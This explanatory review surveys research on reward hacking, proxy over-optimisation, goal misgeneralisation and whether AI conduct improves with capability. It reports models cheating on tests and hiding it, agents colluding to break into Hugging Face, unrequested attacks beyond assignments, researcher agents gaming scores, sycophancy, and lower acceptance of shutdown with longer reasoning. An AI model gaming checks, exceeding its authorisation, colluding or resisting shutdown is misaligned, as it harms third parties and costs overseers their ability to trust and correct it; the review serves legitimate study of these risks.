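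In practice the weights make a large difference. If the school's test counted arithmetic three times as heavily as reading, with a score of 3√*a* + √*b*, the school would choose nine hours of arithmetic and one of reading. The true value would be 4, compared with 4.47 with the best split and 3.16 if the test ignored reading. Including a neglected good, even at the wrong weight, can prevent much of the harm if that good matters more as it becomes scarcer.

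The fragility results concern only which proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy isn't very natural and that they haven't shown that training is likely to produce one. Inferring that such proxies are likely because they are possible would repeat the mistake that Belrose and Pope criticised in counting arguments.

Researchers have found some evidence of spikes in trained networks. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would score highly with image classifiers, and found pictures that looked like static to people but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this. But when Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would fool a reward model, they found only modest gains. Spikes seem common in neural networks, and the danger depends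 on how high they are and whether an agent can reach them.

### Stopping short of the best score

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers should accept a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They note that a model can learn many different rules that fit the same finite set of training examples. For example, a network that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs may associate them with leaves, and then fail when an insect appears elsewhere. Because nobody can fully describe the resulting errors, nobody can calculate in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm.

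They are right that the turning point is hard to predict, though developers may be able to notice after passing it if the harm is visible and reversible. Their claim that strong optimisation will plausibly be harmful by default is harder to support, because it depends on what the errors are like, which they say is unknown. They also stress that training never produces a system that perfectly maximises its objective. That could make the system's goals worse than its designers intended, but it could also stop the system from pursuing the proxy far enough to reach the spikes.

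In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a way to build in such a limit. Her quantiliser chooses at random from some top fraction of the options, such as the best 1 per cent, rather than taking the one with the highest score. Suppose the foundation has 10,000 applications and one score in a thousand contains an enormous error. About ten of the top hundred applications will be there because of errors and ninety will be good projects, so a random pick is worth about 1.7 on average. The application with the highest score will be one of those ten, so picking it is worth nothing.

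The foundation still has to decide how large the top fraction should be. If it chose from the top 0.1 per cent, most of the ten candidates would usually be errors, and its pick would be worth only about 0.3 on average. To set the fraction well, it needs to know roughly how often its scores go badly wrong, and it may not run enough ordinary tests to find out.

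## Experiments in which stronger agents did worse by the true score, 2016–2026

Researchers need to know the true score to find out how often a proxy goes badly wrong. In a simulation they can compute both the proxy and the true score, so they can make an agent stronger and see how each changes.

The best-known example was accidental. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other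 boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for progress towards a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they depend only on the change in the agent's position. If a boat gains 5 points by moving towards the finish and loses 5 by moving back, driving in a circle earns it nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap.

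OpenAI described only one agent in its boat-race example, and a less skilled one might not have finished either, so the example doesn't show that more skill led to a worse result.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared weaker and stronger agents directly. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and then scored them by the true reward, using four simulations:

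- **Traffic.** The agent controls the acceleration of automated cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a highway or where lanes narrow. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration.
- **An epidemic.** The agent tightens, relaxes or keeps social-distancing rules, which have five stages, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The true reward balances health, the economy and political cost.
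- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes the agent decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is based on the expected cost of treatment.
- **Riverraid.** The agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.

The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine settings.

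| Flaw in the reward | Settings | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same aim | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Rewards with the wrong weights did the least damage, as in the example of the school whose test counted arithmetic too heavily but still counted reading. But nine settings are too few to establish a pattern. Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so the rate of five in nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail.

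One of the traffic experiments rewarded high average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge an automated car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp instead, which avoided slowing the highway traffic.

Suppose nine cars are on a 10-kilometre highway and a tenth wants to join. If it joins, all ten drive at 50 km/h and take 12 minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 60 km/h and take 10 minutes. Keeping it on the ramp raises the average speed from 50 to 54 km/h, counting the stationary car as zero. But if the tenth driver takes an hour to arrive, the average commute also rises, from 12 minutes to 15.

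Pan and colleagues rated 23 agents of different sizes at this junction and judged 7 problematic. As their trusted reference, they chose an agent with a single hidden layer of four units.

### Other kinds of capability, and sudden changes

Larger networks don't always make more capable agents, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things.

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, they used a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. With more training, the true reward at first rose along with the flawed one and then fell.
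- **Precision of action.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step. Smaller steps left the flawed reward about the same and reduced the true one.
- **Quality of observation.** In the epidemic, more random testing gave the agent better information. The flawed reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

The agents gained little from finer control or better information even by the flawed proxy score, so these results aren't simple cases of an agent sacrificing the true score for a higher proxy score. They still count against the assumption that greater capability yields better outcomes, since people would normally expect finer control and better information to help.

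In four of the five harmful settings, behaviour changed suddenly at some network size, as it did when the car stopped merging. Studying only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (2026)* also reports a scale threshold in its environment, and found visible reward hacking only in models that also showed a measurable ability to model the evaluator.

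The claim that the stronger agents did worse depends on accepting the researchers' choice of true reward, which is debatable in two settings. In the epidemic setting, the flawed reward ignored political cost. The larger network tightened the rules earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored lower on the true reward because rules imposed before people can see much illness are unpopular, but many people would prefer its policy.

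In the glucose simulation, the larger network gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because it cost more, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. One visit therefore costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient who can't afford insulin might agree that the result was worse, but one who can would probably choose the safer treatment. The three harmful traffic settings are therefore better evidence against the assumption that greater capability yields better outcomes.

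One Riverraid result supports the premise. The researchers rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they steered so well that they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.)

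Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between flawed and true rewards across 30 runs of an agent. It was positive in most of the settings they measured, but the harm still occurred. Most of the flawed rewards would therefore have passed a simple check of the correlation. The exception was the average-speed reward, which such a check might have caught because its correlation was negative.

### A model in place of human judges

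Asking people for the true score at every stage of a language model's training would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the gold score.

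They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and let *R* be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

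Roughly, α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers the score. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and the gain is 1. With 60,000 answers, *d* is about 3.2 and the gain falls to about 0.66, although the proxy gives the chosen answers higher scores than before. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

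A larger reward model delays the decline. If β in the example halves to 0.125, the peak moves to *d* = 4 and the gain there doubles to 2. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million answers. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy more. It started out better and gained less from optimisation.

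This seems to conflict with the traffic results, where larger networks found the loophole. The difference may be because the traffic networks had to learn everything from the reward, whereas both language models could already write well before the experiment began. But comparing only two model sizes doesn't provide much evidence either way. Even so, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites an earlier finding that policy size made no difference as one reason for its choice of language model.

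### What the 2026 experiments revised

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much preference data developers need. They found that the highest attainable gain grows roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log *M*) by only about 1.4.

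The theory also implies that the KL divergence developers allow should grow with log *M*. Developers who allow less miss possible improvements, and those who allow more risk over-optimising. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels, but for the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost as well. The experiments used neither human judges nor retrained language models.

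In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied language models that judge short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, and others answered immediately. The researchers measured both against a gold model they had trained on Reddit votes.

Here the researchers improved the judge rather than the agent. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges trained other models to write, the immediate judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. A separate test compared two versions of the same reasoning judge, an earlier one that was 79.2 per cent accurate and a later one that was 82.3 per cent accurate. The earlier version trained the writer with the higher gold rating.

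The results also complicate the earlier finding about model size. With a reasoning judge, the two smallest writers peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The writer with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and the one with 8 billion at around step 130. The largest writer still reached the highest peak, so it would have been the best choice for developers who knew when to stop training. With an immediate judge, larger writers did better. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence, so the larger writers may have peaked earlier only because they changed more with each step.

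The gold ratings may not have measured good writing. The gold model answers immediately, so it may share the biases of judges that do the same. A different model rated the stories from writers trained with immediate judges higher in only 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. In one setting where an immediate judge did better, 94 per cent of the writer's stories had the same opening line. Few readers would want that, and it suggests that the training had started to exploit the gold model too.

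Some evidence also favours stronger models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. All the agents did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. Longer searches for a solution did not reliably close the gap.

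Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. Some of it certainly is, as with a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that tries honestly and can't make the parts work together also fails the hidden tests, so the result may be partly due to stronger models being better programmers.

### When the reward is correct

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue an unintended goal that had led to good results in training. In CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent learns to go to the end of the level instead, because the two goals nearly always coincide during training.

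In another case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed this bot around the obstacles even though it could see that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck would usually have earned it about zero, which is better than it did when it could still find its way around and followed the bot.

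Shah and colleagues simulated an agent that earned a reward for each tree it cut, in a world where trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that cutting faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the slowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent permanently wiped out the trees.

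*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether agents that fail such tests have lost their skills. In one game, the agent needs keys to open chests, and the test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys has collected more than it can use. The results suggest that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal.

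More varied training sometimes fixes these failures, though better rewards won't. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and to pick up shields against monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, and the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. With episodes of 100 steps, it learned to stop. More varied training also prevented the failure in CoinRun. It is hard to know in advance which kinds of variety will matter. Shah and colleagues built many of their examples deliberately, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

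### Repairing the proxy

In most of these experiments, the researchers kept a flawed reward fixed and optimised harder against it, but developers can change a reward when they see that it is producing bad behaviour. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much retraining the reward model could help. If developers divide reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, every stage starts on the steep early part of the curve. The final gold score is then higher by β*d* log *k*, or about 1.4β*d* with four stages. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and the gain can't keep growing with *k* forever.

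*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions other remedies for reward hacking. One method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers meant, given the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. Another averages the parameters of several reward models to reduce the effect of their individual errors.

Developers also have to notice the problem. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors, all simple first attempts, that compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They measured how often each detector rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one; guessing would score 50 per cent. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 88 per cent and another 45 per cent, and every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. A person watching the ramp at the highway junction would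 have spotted the problem at once, but political damage or harm to a patient may take much longer to show.

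## Whether language models' conduct improves with capability, 2021–2026

Unlike the agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations, language models learn from human writing as well as from rewards, and that writing includes a great deal about right and wrong. A more capable model might therefore learn more about morality and follow instructions better, but it might also get better at imitating people's faults or finding ways around rules.

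Since 2021, researchers have tested whether conduct improves with capability mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The results depend a good deal on whether a benchmark tests a model's knowledge or its conduct.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, contains 817 questions on topics that many people hold false beliefs about. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) recounts that larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. For example, a small model that has learned little about knuckle-cracking may answer a question about it vaguely. A larger model has learned that people often say it causes arthritis, and may repeat the claim because it was trained to predict what people write.

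*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) presents 11 datasets from a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, Redefine, the model must treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model good enough at arithmetic to compute the sum, 1107, may answer 1.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. As size increased, performance rose steadily on one task and fell and then recovered on the other six.

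Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, such as the sum in Redefine. Small models can do neither the sum nor the real task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the sum, and the largest can ignore it. Putting a single worked example in the prompt made the four remaining curves flat or U-shaped.

The recovery was incomplete, since on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. But the results show that a downward trend over one range of sizes may not continue, and the same caution applies to upward trends.

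Inverse scaling still occurs in recent models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems on which small models averaged 66.1 per cent and large ones 41.5 per cent. Small models necessarily scored higher on this set, because it consisted of the problems that showed inverse scaling. Such problems made up between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of each benchmark. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) is a better guide to how common the effect is. It compared smaller and larger models from the same families on questions about images, and found inverse scaling in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 per cent.

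The results show that a bigger model isn't better at everything, which few people dispute. They are weaker evidence about conduct, because most of these tasks test reading or reasoning, where a wrong answer isn't misconduct.

### Models that behave better when told to

Deep Ganguli, Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied conduct more directly in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They asked models questions that invited stereotyped or discriminatory answers, with and without an instruction to avoid bias. The instruction began to reduce bias in models with about 22 billion parameters, and generally worked better in larger models and in models with more training on human feedback. Without the instruction, larger models gave more biased answers on one of the tests.

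The same increase in size could make a model's default behaviour worse and its instructed behaviour better. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that capability improves conduct if someone asks for good conduct. A model that follows instructions better would presumably also be better at giving biased answers when asked, unless its developers had trained it to refuse.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

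In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, which were set so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two sets of scores put the models in the same order, and −100 per cent means that the orders are opposite.

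| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
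| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models were much better at recognising moral considerations, but they flattered users more and tended to behave worse in the adventure games. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not. The orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect this, because it implies that an agent can understand why others object to its goals and still pursue them.

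Some of the negative figures may not show worse conduct. The weapons benchmark counts knowledge as unsafe, so a model that learns more biology will nearly always score lower on it. Scores on MACHIAVELLI varied little between models, so a large difference in rank could reflect a small difference in behaviour. Sycophancy is the clearest case of conduct getting worse. The correlation was almost the same (−65.6 per cent) in base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, so chat training can't be the whole explanation.

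In 2021 TruthfulQA was a leading example of a benchmark on which larger models did worse, but by 2024 scores on it rose with capability about as reliably as scores on an ordinary knowledge test. Ren and colleagues worry that a developer could train a bigger model, point to its higher TruthfulQA score and advertise this as safety research, which they call safetywashing. The high correlation still supports the premise that greater capability yields better outcomes, because users benefit if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, whatever the developer calls the work.

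### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent enough to be described by a utility function. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer.

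For each model they fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to every outcome. The model's probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is ½, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. The closer this formula comes to the model's actual choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

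Larger models made more coherent choices. The largest almost never chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Coherent preferences can still be bad, and the models' preferences were mixed. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. However, larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more intelligent systems seek power whatever their goals.

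Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had been reversed. Larger models tended to rank the more severe reversals lower than smaller models did. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts this pattern, but the evidence consists of questionnaire answers, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. The format may also exaggerate some preferences. A model that considers two outcomes equal can express this only by answering "A" half the time, so a slight bias in how it responds to wording could look like a value.

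### When more reasoning makes things worse

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports tasks on which this lowers accuracy. In the simplest, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant mathematics, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent when the question contained five distractions and the model chose how long to reason.

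In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Opus 4 at first relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it other students' details and grades largely fixed the problem.

Gema and colleagues then tested conduct by asking models whether they minded being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The share rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and hardly changed for R1. Sonnet 4's reasoning often included the question of whether its preference for continuing was real or simulated.

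Gema and colleagues designed the main tasks to make reasoning fail, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. A developer who tests a model's conduct only with short reasoning may miss how it behaves with long reasoning.

### Systematic and random failures

A system can fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these with a standard formula from statistics:

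error = bias² + variance

If the right answer to a question is 100, a model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10, a variance of 0 and an average squared error of 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has a bias of 0, because its average answer is correct, but its variance and average squared error are both 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

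They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which they used to study size. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times to see how much the answers varied. (For the multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence.)

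The models' failures were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so difficulty alone could have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question and software repair into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as successful, but their errors were noticeably more incoherent.

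On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. If squared bias fell from 64 to 4 and variance from 36 to 16, total error would fall from 100 to 20, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, would rise from 36 to 80 per cent.

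Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently.

These results cast doubt on the premise because people give more capable systems longer and harder jobs, the kind on which failures were least predictable. Averaging several attempts reduces the randomness, but it doesn't help when a single attempt does irreversible harm, such as deleting a customer's records.

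Random failures also fit poorly with the picture of AI as a single-minded optimiser. In Bostrom's argument, a capable system with the wrong goal pursues it steadily and acquires resources along the way, whereas random failures don't follow a consistent plan. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for objectives that don't match what developers intended. If greater capability drives both the variance and a model's departures from its training objective towards zero, most of the remaining error will come from the mismatch between that objective and the intended one. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful mismatch, so their experiments can't show how bad it would get. A model can also score well on coherence while pursuing the wrong objective,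 as the car that stopped on the highway ramp would.

### Cheating and break-ins in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so much that its measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) gives three estimates.

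| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated more often than any other publicly tested model and sometimes tried to hide it.

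GPT-5.6 wasn't clearly the most capable model, though. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By that cautious measure, at least one more capable model cheated less. Differences in how developers train their models may affect cheating as much as differences in capability do.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. In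 a short summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

Hundreds of agents kept up a coordinated effort for days, so the attack doesn't look much like an industrial accident. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. This fits the exception in *The Hot Mess of AI*, because the agents were reward hacking as a group, pursuing a score that no longer matched what OpenAI wanted. Less capable agents would probably have failed to coordinate or to break in, so in this case more ability led to more harm. But not every agent took part, and at least one judged another's actions malicious and refused.

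The evidence is limited. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. One incident also can't establish a trend across models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute directly compared two models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a complete simulation, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so its rate doesn't show how often customers should expect such behaviour.

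Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but this doesn't show that it was more inclined to attack. The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the rate at which attempts succeed:

- Both models might attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs. If Sol succeeded in about 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, the completed rates would be 6.3 and 29.2 per cent. Astra would be more able and no worse inclined.
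- Both might succeed in 80 per cent of their attempts. Sol would then have tried in about 8 per cent of runs and Astra in about 37 per cent, so Astra would be much worse inclined.

Counting failed attempts as well as completed ones would help to show whether more capable models are more inclined to misbehave or only better at it, though a model may also try more often because it recognises more opportunities. The distinction matters to developers because a worse inclination calls for different training, while greater ability with the same inclination mainly calls for tighter limits on access. It matters less to the owners of the targets, because an agent that gets better at acting on the same bad inclinations already makes outcomes worse for them.

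In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A later version evidently doesn't always behave better. But the models people use could still behave better than the models developers train, because a company can hold back those that fail in ways its tests catch.

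### Capable models that repair other models

The best recent evidence for the premise comes from using capable models to correct other models' conduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one graphics processor and shared their results.

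Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. If a model resists 60 per cent of jailbreaks and training raises this to 90 per cent, the method has closed 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the scores from several benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 75 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This kept an agent from doing well by training the model for one test and neglecting the rest. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

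The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and, for the most part, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run and a person $150, so the agents could be useful even if each of their ideas were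 somewhat worse.

In an early trial, an agent based on the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 helped train an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on simulated conversations covering the ten failures. The released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also flagged cheating by automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the team reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

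This is strong evidence that capability can improve conduct when people have defined the failure and can measure it. The researchers created many of the conditions that made it work. They chose the goals, hid the final test and set up a separate AI monitor to check the agents' code. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as Goodhart's law suggests.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers alignment research that AI agents carry out and people can't easily check. Even if no agent sabotages the work, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers may then release a dangerous model believing it is safe. More capable agents would make some of these errors less often, but they might also make the remaining ones more convincing.

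### Better behaved and more dangerous

Before releasing a major model, companies usually publish a system card reporting its test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes the model as the best aligned the company had released, on essentially every measure available to it. The card also says the model probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any of its predecessors.

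Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, so they may face more danger with her.

A model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage if people trust it with more important systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time, an average of 10 cents a task. If a newer model does so only once in 100,000 tasks but causes $100,000 of damage each time, the average is $1 a task, ten times as much.

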